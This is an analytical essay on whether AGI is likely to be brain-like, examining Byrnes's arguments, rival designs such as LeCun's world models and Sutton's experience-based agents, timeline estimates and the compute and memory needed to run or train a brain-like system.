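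Byrnes replied that the Nicaraguan children had made a new language from scratch. He also changed a sentence in his essay. He had written that simulations based on a correct and complete theory of the cortex would do everything a real cortex does, and he now writes only that people could turn such a theory into simulations with those abilities. The change allows for a correct algorithm that fails because it lacks a suitable environment to learn in. Byrnes doesn't expect this problem to delay anyone for long. He guesses that a simulated world where the young AGI can move around and stack blocks, together with free use of the internet, "especially YouTube", would probably be adequate.

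The Nicaraguan case shows that children can go beyond the examples available to them, which is all Byrnes needs to argue that brains are not limited by human data. It does not show what a brain can do in isolation, because the children had one another.

It is less clear what the children used to do it. Another commenter asked whether people have a hard-coded "language instinct". If they do, the new grammar came partly from something evolution had already put in place, and the episode is weaker evidence for the power of a general learning algorithm. Byrnes answered that inventing grammar is more or less a result of general competence. He pointed out that language areas are similar to the rest of the cortex, and that recursion, which some people consider special to language, also occurs in vision and planning. People can recognise a picture inside a picture, or make a plan within a plan. Much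 of this reply rests on cortical uniformity, so the sign language is not really independent evidence for a general-purpose cortex.

Systems unlike the brain may also be able to invent a language. A commenter cited *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, a 2017 paper by Mordatch and Abbeel. Their artificial agents started from random values in a shared environment, with no language in their training data, and learned to exchange symbols with interpretable meanings. Byrnes replied that these agents were not LLMs and did not learn by imitation, so his point about LLMs stood. He was right, but the agents did not have a cortex either. Their symbols were far from a full human language, but the experiment suggests that giving up imitation may matter more than copying the brain.

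### One core or twenty parts?

Greenblatt objected that the brain "seems way more complex than LLMs". Byrnes thinks people easily overstate its complexity, because they count things that AGI can do without. For instance, the brain contains instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting. It also has a cerebellum, but some people without one live independently and hold down a job.

People also tend to confuse a learning algorithm with what it has learned. The inside of a trained image-recognition network is bewildering, but a fairly simple training procedure produced it, and nobody had to design the details. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Byrnes says that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is "a dramatically easier task" than understanding the brain, and likens the easier task to knowing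 how to train such a network.

Greenblatt was not persuaded, replying that even the parts of the brain that learn from scratch are probably much more complex than an LLM. He also guessed that a version of the brain's algorithm simplified to the complexity of the core LLM algorithm would perform far worse. Another commenter found it incoherent to cite brains as evidence for a core simpler than LLMs, since brains are messier.

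Byrnes's best reason to expect the brain's learning algorithm to be simple is that people can learn things very unlike anything in the environment where they evolved, such as quantum mechanics. He thinks a learning algorithm has to rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things often consist of other things. He can see how an algorithm built on such principles might eventually invent quantum mechanics, but not how a horribly complicated contraption could.

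This is a good argument that the algorithm must be general, but it puts no definite limit on the number of parts. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out and each making the system somewhat smarter. The genome has plenty of room for 20. Evolution works by small changes, so each innovation probably had to be useful when it first appeared. The commenter admitted that one of them could still account for most of the value. Another person replied that people who copy a finished machine piece by piece may see nothing work until the last piece is in, even if its inventors improved it gradually. (Byrnes's own reply was mainly about how little work would remain after the first impressive results, which belongs to the dispute over takeoff.)

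A different commenter suspected that the cortex looks simple because people know almost nothing about its algorithm, which makes it easy to imagine as something neater than a transformer. People know in detail how a transformer works, and it disappoints them as a candidate for the core of intelligence. Someone replied that a page or less is enough to describe each main component of a transformer, and that Byrnes was probably not expecting anything shorter. On that reading, "simple(ish)" means about as simple as the ideas behind LLMs, which, as Greenblatt pointed out, took many years of research to turn into the present systems.

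### Have transformers already captured the cortex?

If AI researchers have already found most of what the cortex does, whatever LLMs lack must be elsewhere in the brain. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, held roughly this view. The commenter thought that the cortex and transformers both build a giant predictive model of the world, but that LLMs have nothing equivalent to the regions beneath the cortex. AGI would therefore probably be a hybrid, "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". The commenter allowed that this might be the bias of someone who had studied the basal ganglia and not the cortex. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the cortex is the part that LLMs are missing.

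Another commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter, who was not a neuroscientist, deferred to Millidge's expertise and did not repeat his reasons. The commenter added that researchers might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain because biological networks work so differently; for example, they cannot carry out backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting an artificial network's settings, in its usual form. Byrnes agrees about backpropagation, and says researchers have proposed a huge number of ways neurons might achieve something similar.

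Some neuroscience supports Millidge. The University of Oxford has announced a model in which the layers of the cortex carry out self-supervised learning, which means learning from input without human labels. LLMs learn this way when they are trained to predict the next word. Kevin Nejad led the work in the lab of Rui Ponte Costa, who says the layered cortex "may be purpose-built" for such learning. Future experiments still need to test the model's predictions, so for now it describes one way the cortex might work.

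Byrnes could accept the Oxford model and keep most of his argument. He already thinks that brains and LLMs both use self-supervised learning. Two systems that learn from the same sort of prediction can also differ in how well they perform. He cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, perform differently as they grow, although both learn to predict text.

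One reply to the Millidge quotation went too far in the other direction. Its writer claimed that the cortex cannot work like an artificial network because it cannot learn a conditioned response, such as blinking at a sound that comes just before a puff of air, which an artificial network learns easily. Someone else pointed out that the cerebellum handles the simplest form of eyeblink conditioning, but when there is a gap between the sound and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its prefrontal cortex.

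The commenter who quoted Millidge also made an argument from AI systems alone. Several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match its performance but do not substantially exceed it. The commenter inferred that all of them share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. If so, an algorithm taken from the cortex might also only match the transformer.

Someone replied that the bottleneck might come from the whole approach. Developers train all these networks in much the same way, to predict large amounts of text, so the limit could come from the text or the training method. That would fit Byrnes's view that imitation holds LLMs back. The match between these designs is decent evidence that replacing one part of a language model with another will not bring large gains, but it is weak evidence about an algorithm that learns differently, as Byrnes expects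 the cortex's algorithm to do.

### From possible to likely first

Greenblatt could accept the existence proof and still doubt that researchers will find the cortex's algorithm first. Byrnes's argument depends most on this last claim, that they will find it first, and he offers the least support for it.

Researchers can study a working cortex, which gives the brain-like route one real advantage over other new designs, since those have no finished example. Byrnes expects that once someone understands in broad outline how the brain figures things out, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help with the details.

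Having the brain as an example has not been enough so far. Byrnes says there are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, that they all disagree, and that the simulations based on them are toys with no modern practical use. People have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he allows that success could take a hundred years, which would give other designs more time to reach AGI first. According to the summary of "The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence", a commentary in The Transmitter, many of the developments behind AI's recent success diverged from neuroscience, and the trend will probably continue.

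The answer also depends on how many separate ideas the brain's learning algorithm relies on. If its core is one compact idea, a single discovery might be enough, and a small group could make it. If it relies on 20 useful innovations, developers could add some of them to language models as they go, and a hybrid might reach AGI before anyone has the full set. Byrnes's doubts about such additions rest on his view that the cortex has one essential ingredient, which is the point in dispute.

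Byrnes's argument from general principles also applies to more than the cortex. If intelligence depends on regularities as widespread as "patterns tend to recur", many different algorithms might exploit them. One commenter similarly described brain-like AI as one option in a large space of possible successors to language models. Byrnes's case would be much stronger if every sufficiently powerful learning algorithm had to resemble the cortex's, but we can't infer that from one example, the human brain.

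## If language models fall short, what else could reach AGI?

Researchers who doubt that language models will reach AGI disagree about what would. Some want to give language models lasting memory. Others would start again with a system that learns from video, from the results of its own actions, or by searching for short programs. Most of these designs share something with the brain, so the probability of brain-like AGI depends partly on how broadly "brain-like" is defined.

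### Language models with lasting memory

An LLM stops learning when its developers release it. It can use the text it is given, including the conversation so far, but it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers of hybrids try to fix this. The simplest method is to store notes in a database and look up the relevant ones for each task. A more ambitious method is to keep adjusting the model's internal settings while people use it. This is difficult because training on new material tends to erase what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

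A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1*, who had long worked in a lab that builds detailed models of the cortex, agreed with Byrnes that LLMs are hitting a wall. The commenter still expected AGI to come first from hybrids that combine LLMs with memory and other software, and thought this was probably possible even with the models of mid-2025. In the commenter's view, such a system could learn any new skill but might start out less intelligent than a person. Another commenter thought a series of "architectural hacks" had brought developers further on continual learning than on the other obstacles people usually name, but that they were still far from solving it.

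Byrnes used the example of running a restaurant to explain his objection to the usual plans for getting AGI from LLMs. People who expect this, he says, tend to imagine a research project that would collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners and train the model on them, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner has learned the trade that way. The person he was answering saw no important difference, provided the process was quick and cheap, and thought that people would also benefit from such training materials if one person could learn a skill and pass it to everyone else. Byrnes agreed that the method would hardly matter if it always worked quickly and cheaply, but he doubts that it would, because the data for some tasks doesn't exist.

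A hybrid that could learn the restaurant trade on the job would avoid this objection. Byrnes has said in passing that he doesn't think developers can turn an LLM's training into real continual learning, but he gave no argument.

The language model could also be the smaller part of the system. One commenter suggested putting an LLM into the Steering Subsystem of a brain-like AGI to check each plan for the risk of human extinction. That system would still be a brain-like AGI, so its success would support Byrnes's forecast.

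### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In September 2026 he said at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead.

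An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text. A JEPA could learn from video, for example by predicting the next few seconds from the last few. One network, *E*, turns each clip into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another network, *P*, tries to predict the summary of the later clip, *y*, from the summary of the earlier one, *x*. Training reduces the error:

error = distance between *P*(*E*(*x*)) and *E*(*y*)

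Because the system predicts a summary rather than the video itself, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. However, if *E* gave every clip the same summary, the error could fall to zero without the system learning anything, so the training method has to prevent this.

A JEPA only makes predictions, but LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a larger system that uses one to choose actions. The system proposes a series of actions, predicts the results and gives them a cost, which measures how undesirable they are. It then looks for actions with a lower cost. Its designers fix some of the costs in advance, much as evolution fixed hunger and pain, and the system learns to anticipate them. LeCun suggests counterparts in the mammalian brain for the main parts of this design, including the amygdala for the fixed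 costs and the hippocampus for short-term memory.

He defends learning from the physical world by comparing an LLM with a four-year-old. The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, gives his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes of visual information a second:

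LLM: 20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds the child's total to about 100 terabytes. The comparison shows how much an LLM misses if it learns only from text, but it exaggerates the difference. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so a megabyte of vision contains much less new information than a megabyte of text. Children who are blind from birth still grow up to be intelligent.

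If LeCun's figures are a fair comparison, they also weaken the data efficiency argument for wanting the brain's algorithm, because his four-year-old has received more data than the LLM. A reader whom Byrnes had persuaded made this argument, saying the human brain shows that other kinds of AGI will be much more data-efficient than LLMs. The child may have had better data rather than a better algorithm.

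### Agents that learn from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is running out of useful human data in areas such as mathematics and coding. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the approach.

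Their agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of many separate conversations. At each step it would observe its surroundings, act and receive a reward. It would update how it chooses actions, its estimate of future reward and its model of how the world responds, and use that model to plan. The reward would come from measurements of the world rather than a person's opinion of each answer. For example, the reward for an agent helping someone get fitter might depend on that person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

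Sutton's approach has even more in common with Byrnes's account of the brain than LeCun's design does, because continual learning is central to it. Sutton said on a podcast in 2025 that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But he looks for the algorithm through mathematics and computer experiments rather than waiting for neuroscientists to find it. Byrnes wrote in a comment that Sutton is, "alas", hard at work on new learning algorithms.

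The difficulty is getting enough experience. As another commenter pointed out, AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because it needed only the rules and the objective. An agent that has to learn how to run a company cannot found a million companies to see which ones fail. Brain-like AGI has the same problem, since Byrnes also expects it to start from scratch.

Neither LeCun nor Sutton has promised quick results. In 2024 LeCun said his plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and probably much longer. Sutton gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030.

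### Program synthesis

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, co-founded a lab called Ndea in 2025 to work on program synthesis. Each of the original ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program-synthesis system looks for a short program that reproduces all the examples, then runs it on a new grid. It can also save useful pieces of the program for later puzzles.

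The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 basic operations to choose from, there are 100¹⁰, or 100 billion billion, programs of ten steps. Chollet proposes letting a neural network guess which operations are worth trying. If it could narrow the choice to five at each step, fewer than 10 million programs would remain, and a computer could check them all.

Language models can do the guessing too. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt described having an LLM write about 8,000 candidate programs for each puzzle and using the puzzle's examples to pick the good ones. This system is a hybrid, so program synthesis could succeed without replacing language models. Chollet's approach has little in common with the brain's learning algorithm, although people also combine quick guesses with careful checking.

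### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would copy the brain most closely and require the least understanding of how it thinks. Researchers would preserve a brain, scan it in enough detail to record every neuron and connection, work out how each type of cell behaves, and simulate the whole network. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the simulation would think as the original person did, even if nobody understood how. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described these steps in a 2008 roadmap.

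Whole-brain emulation will probably come too late to be the first route to AGI. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists, whose typical guesses for the first emulation were around 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Even the mouse date is later than Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for the next paradigm. Work on emulation might still help brain-like AGI, because researchers could use detailed scans of a mouse's cortex to figure out its learning algorithm long before anyone could emulate a person.

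### Which designs would count as brain-like?

LeCun's design and the one by Sutton and Silver both learn a model of the world, plan with it, and choose plans by a built-in reward or cost. Byrnes says the brain does all of this. Any such system that learns largely from scratch is therefore brain-like in a broad sense. To be brain-like in a narrow sense, it must also learn in the same way as the cortex.

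LeCun's system is brain-like in the broad sense, since its fixed cost functions do roughly the job of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem and most of the rest of the system learns. It isn't known to be brain-like in the narrow sense, because it learns by backpropagation and nobody knows how the cortex learns. If neuroscientists later discovered that the cortex trains itself to predict summaries much as a JEPA does, LeCun's design would be closer to brain-like in the narrow sense than we can now tell.

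| Design | What it shares with the brain | Brain-like in the broad sense? | Brain-like in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with lasting memory | Learning during use | No | No |
| LeCun's world models | Learned world model, planning, built-in costs | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Sutton and Silver's agents | Learned world model, planning, reward, continual learning | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
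| Chollet's program synthesis | Quick guesses combined with careful checking | No | No |
| Whole brain emulation | Everything, including one person's memories | A separate route | A separate route |

To see how much the definition matters, suppose someone assumes that AGI will come from a design very different from LLMs. This person gives 30% to the cortex's own algorithm, 25% to LeCun's design and 45% to designs that are not brain-like in either sense. These numbers are made up. The probability of brain-like AGI, given the assumption, is then:

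Narrow: 30%

Broad: 30% + 25% = 55%

Under the narrow definition, the person agrees with Greenblatt that brain-like AGI does not get a majority of the probability, but under the broad one they disagree, even though their views on each design and on how the brain works are the same. The probability of brain-like AGI would change even more between the two definitions for anyone who also gave some probability to Sutton and Silver's agents.

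The assumption also leaves unclear which designs count as "very different" from an LLM. LeCun's models are deep networks, and many JEPAs use transformers, as LLMs do. If that makes his design too similar to an LLM to count, it drops out of the calculation, and the cortex's algorithm then has 30 of the remaining 75 percentage points, or 40%.

Byrnes does not always use the narrow sense. When he calls the cortex "the secret sauce", he means a specific algorithm that nobody has found. But he also wrote a reply to LeCun's 2022 paper, on how to make such a system safe, and in October 2025 he described himself as "arguably the only person on Earth" working on that problem. His research is on the safety of brain-like AGI, so he evidently thinks much of it applies to LeCun's design.

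The best definition depends on which of Byrnes's claims is at issue. His worry about alien motives applies to any powerful planner whose reward comes from programmers, so the broad sense is enough. (LeCun says he does not share this worry in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).) But Byrnes also expects the next paradigm to need very little computing power, largely because of his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and a system that resembles the brain only in outline might need more. His forecast that AGI will be brain-like is therefore easier to defend in the broad sense, but some of his most striking predictions require the narrow one.

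### Birds and aircraft

One option in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll was a machine related to the brain as a plane is to a bird. People have long used this comparison to argue against copying nature. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that people succeeded in building flying machines when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. By the same reasoning, perhaps AGI will not need a cortex.

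The early inventors copied more from birds than this suggests. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders inspired the Wright brothers, studied birds' wings closely. Wilbur Wright drew on his observations of buzzards when he worked out how to keep an aircraft balanced by twisting its wings. These inventors kept the curved wing but left out the flapping and the feathers, so their aircraft were bird-like only in the broad sense.

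Brain-like AI might turn out to be the best design without being the first to reach AGI. Similarly, the first people to make a free flight went up in a balloon in 1783, 120 years before the Wrights' first powered flight. Someone in 1700 who bet that a birdlike machine would fly first would have been wrong, although winged machines later proved far more useful.

Convolutional networks are a good example of AI successfully copying the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places. Kunihiko Fukushima used a similar arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and LeCun later trained convolutional networks, which are of this type, to read handwritten digits. They became the standard method for recognising images. But LeCun trained them by backpropagation, which the brain cannot carry out in its usual form.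 Transformers later did as well on images with much less of this structure built in, given enough data. Copying the visual cortex was therefore useful early on, but it wasn't the only way to build a good image-recognition system.

Aircraft engineers could leave out feathers because they could measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel. No comparable test shows which parts of the brain produce intelligence. Because AI researchers have less theory to guide them, a working example is more valuable to them but also harder to copy. Byrnes thinks the cortex's algorithm is the part that matters, and that details such as the brain's instructions for vomiting can be left out, as feathers were. If he is wrong, researchers might spend decades copying features that intelligence doesn't need.

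A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* raised a similar objection based on Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observed that general methods that use a lot of computing power have usually beaten methods with human knowledge built in. The commenter thought Byrnes was predicting the reverse, that a more complex design would beat a simple one that scales. Byrnes replied that brain-like AGI would also be a general learning method, and that Sutton's lesson doesn't imply that all such methods are equally good or that people have found them all. This is a good answer if the cortex's algorithm is as simple as Byrnes thinks, but the objection is much stronger if the algorithm consists of many special tricks.

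### How closely would AGI be related to LLMs?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. He treats the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010, and the transformer from 2017. Today's chatbots all have a recent common ancestor, and Alexander asks how far back they would share one with an AGI that is not an LLM.

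Alexander thinks AGI will probably still use deep learning, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce its learning on computers. He says even well-known critics of LLMs still see a role for deep learning. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from it, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

He then estimates how long the next big discovery will take, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In a common mathematical form, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is:

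*T* / (*T* + *t*)

This chance is one half when *t* equals *T*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median estimate for a discovery of the same importance is nine more years. For one as important as deep learning, it is sixteen. The chance reaches 25% when *t* is a third of *T*, which is three years for a discovery as important as the transformer and a little over five for one as important as deep learning. Alexander concludes that even people sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25% chance of its arriving within three to five years. He expects the actual wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast.

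Readers objected that the estimate relies on a single data point. Alexander's own dates give very different intervals, since deep learning came 43 years after networks with several layers, and the transformer only seven years after deep learning. People also choose such landmarks in hindsight, and different choices could give longer or shorter intervals. A more serious problem is that the next discovery as important as the transformer may not be enough for AGI. If it had a one-in-three chance of being enough, the 25% would fall to about 8%.

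The same method gives a much later date for brain-like AGI in the narrow sense. The cortex's algorithm might have little in common with deep learning. If so, its last common ancestor with LLMs could be the neural networks of the 1950s. *T* would then be about 70 years, and the chance of a discovery wouldn't reach 25% for about 23 years, which is almost the end of Byrnes's range. The exact figure deserves little weight, but the method suggests that close relatives of today's systems will arrive before distant ones.

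Byrnes could answer that the discovery may already have happened. He has pointed out that researchers have been developing many alternatives to LLMs for years or decades, and that nobody hears of them because they don't yet do anything impressive. Alexander also thinks plenty of proposals exist, but he expects the leading AI companies to be the ones that try them. He thinks they won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would spend a few months testing the ideas they already had, and progress would continue from where LLMs left off. That process would favour hybrids and other deep networks, which the companies already know how to train. Byrnes instead expects the breakthrough to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results online.

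One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years if LLMs fall short. Neuroscience, the commenter wrote, is an old field that has not found the brain's core algorithm. Another commenter argued from the number of AI papers published each month, which doubled about every two years between 1994 and 2023. If this continues and ASI is six years away, there will be three more doublings, so almost 90% of the papers that precede ASI are still to come, and the crucial idea is probably in one of them. This calculation assumes a date for ASI, so it can't be evidence for one. But decades of failure are weaker evidence against a breakthrough than they seem, because most of the research may still be to come.

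### Could AI systems find the new design?

Many people who expect AI to automate research would say that LLM agents, not people, will discover the successor to LLMs. Byrnes disagrees, because he expects LLMs to remain tools that help human researchers. He also isn't sure he would care if the prediction came true, because most AI safety researchers already work on the period before that successor arrives, and he wants to discuss what happens afterward.

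One commenter suggested that an LLM might find the core of intelligence by brute force, as evolution did. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning can combine simple procedures into more advanced ones, and might eventually find the right combination. Byrnes replied that a learning algorithm can come from either research, in which someone runs small experiments, puzzles over the results and tries again, or blind search. He said that every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, came from research, and that blind search had at most set a few numbers. The commenter accepted this but thought that LLMs with reinforcement learning were a far more powerful way to search than any before, and that even if blind search succeeded only once before superintelligence, that would be enough.

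Automated search has already done more than set a few numbers. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a program that developed a learning rule from the experience of many agents. The rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games. People still designed the networks and the search, so this is a long way from discovering a new paradigm.

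Another commenter argued that LLMs only need to become excellent AI researchers, since a billion copies of someone like Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, could create ASI. Byrnes asked what the copies would do, and wrote that if they would invent a better paradigm, he and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed.

It is unclear whether AI researchers would choose a brain-like design. One commenter objected to the idea of a single "next paradigm AI", describing brain-like AI as one of many possible designs, some of them safer. The number of possible designs doesn't by itself make brain-like AGI unlikely, because researchers start from things that work, as the brain does, rather than choosing at random. AI systems could help the brain-like route by reading all 100,000 of the neuroscience papers that Byrnes mentions, which no person can do. But they could also run far more experiments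 than people can, including on designs that resemble neither a brain nor an LLM. The more they relied on such experiments, the less reason there would be to expect the result to resemble a cortex.

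## How much computing power would brain-like AGI need?

Finding a successor to language models will require training many candidate designs, and the cost of each attempt limits who can take part. If training a human-level system costs a few thousand dollars, a university group could find the right design and show that it works. If it costs hundreds of millions, the companies that already own large data centres will probably find it first, and they are more likely to try designs close to the ones they know. Cheap training would therefore help the brain-like route, although big companies could run cheap experiments too.

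In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming card would be enough to run human-level AGI at human speed, and also to train it from scratch. Once people know the method, he thinks, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could use it to train a superintelligence. (This is also one of his reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff.)

### Checking the one-card claim

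Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need 1,000 times less than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his claim comes to:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP

He says that training might take "many months" on a single card. He actually expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, chips that Nvidia makes for data centres, and to finish in "maybe a couple weeks". The times depend on the speeds one assumes:

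One RTX 4090 gaming card at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second: 7.6 years

One card at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second: 7.6 months

Ten H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each: 23 days

The first speed is the one Byrnes uses for the RTX 4090. The second is about the highest anyone in these discussions claims for that card, and it applies only to low-precision matrix multiplication. "Many months" is therefore right only if the brain's algorithm suits that kind of arithmetic, or if training takes much less than 2 × 10²² FLOP. The H100 figure is also based on peak speed. At 40% of peak, which is more realistic for a training run, ten H100s would take about eight weeks.

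So "a couple weeks" is too optimistic by a factor of two to four, a small error for such a rough estimate. Byrnes's numbers are roughly consistent with one another, but that doesn't show that 2 × 10²² FLOP would be enough.

His schedule also requires the system to learn much faster than a person. A card that ran an AGI at human speed would need 20 years to give it the experience of a 20-year-old, and doing so in two weeks means learning about 500 times faster. Byrnes assumes a speedup of at least 100, partly from faster hardware and partly from learning many things in parallel. Nobody knows how much parallel learning the cortex's algorithm would allow, since much of what a child learns builds on earlier lessons.

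### A lifetime of brain activity

Another way to estimate training compute is to add up the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Ajeya Cotra used this estimate, which became known as the "lifetime anchor", as one of several reference points in a 2020 report on when advanced AI might arrive.

The calculation needs a speed for the brain. Joe Carlsmith estimated one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by counting spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send one another through synapses. He multiplied the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second by the number of operations a computer might need to reproduce the effect of each:

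(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain's total by the age of 20 is:

6.3 × 10²¹ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Byrnes's 2 × 10²² is near the bottom of this range, and GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ is near the top. The top of the range is about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. The lifetime anchor is therefore consistent with his claim but gives no particular reason to believe it.

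### Why Byrnes chooses the low end

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method but uses lower values for both the number of spikes reaching synapses each second and the FLOP needed per spike. He thinks the evidence favours 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵, with each receiving a spike about once every ten seconds on average. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty, citing a model in which the branches of a neuron mostly compute simple ANDs and ORs. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a very conservative upper bound, which is close to the speed of an RTX 4090.

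Byrnes considers this estimate conservative because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. Byrnes gives the real example of the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make the games run at normal speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although less faithful imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

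For this reason Byrnes feels comfortable lowering his estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, though he says he is "stating this without justification". The one-card claim depends heavily on this reduction. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, an RTX 4090 would take about 24 years to reproduce 20 years of brain activity. With the reduction, it would take about three months.

Several people who disagree with Byrnes get figures near 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. One commenter pointed out that most possible connections between neurons don't exist. Graphics cards are built to multiply full grids of numbers, so most of their multiplications would be by zero. A computer engineer assumed that a chip would have to update each connection 1,000 times a second. The researcher known as davidad argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. Byrnes's general answer is that a chip need not copy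 the brain's wiring. For instance, the cortex contains small columns of about 100 neurons, and a programmer who knew what a column does might replace it with a single short function. This is reasonable, but nobody can check it until someone works out what the columns do.

Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a much higher figure than Byrnes. In early 2023, their median estimate for running a human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 3,000 times his upper bound. He suspects they were imagining a much larger language model. If so, their forecast has little bearing on brain-like AGI.

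All of these speeds are for running an AGI, and training could take far more compute. Byrnes assumes that raising a 20-year-old takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of adult thought. He contrasts this with Holden Karnofsky's estimate, apparently extrapolated from language models, that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. Even at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a ratio of 300 million would bring training to about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 50,000 times GPT-4's total. Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference and attributes it to different algorithms. His low estimate for training therefore depends on brain-like AGI learning from about as much experience as a person does, however many FLOP per second it takes to match the brain.

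### Would it fit in memory?

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a gaming card would run out of memory. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each one needs a byte:

100 trillion × 1 byte = 100 terabytes

The RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times too little. The commenter then tried much more generous assumptions, with one adjustable setting per 100 synapses and two bits per setting. The total was still 250 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory that training requires.

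Byrnes thinks counting synapses greatly overstates how much a person knows. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fit into 100 gigabytes and held 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person. A person's knowledge of such things would then take up about 1 gigabyte. Byrnes thinks roughly 10% of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. He checked this figure by noting that it equals permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too high.

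On this estimate, the brain has about 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes attributes this to synapses doing calculations as well as storing information. If 1,000 different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, while a computer can store one copy and look it up each time.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An AGI that needed that much memory would not fit on a 32-gigabyte card. Byrnes kept his overall conclusion because 100 gigabytes was an upper limit and he had already allowed for some error.

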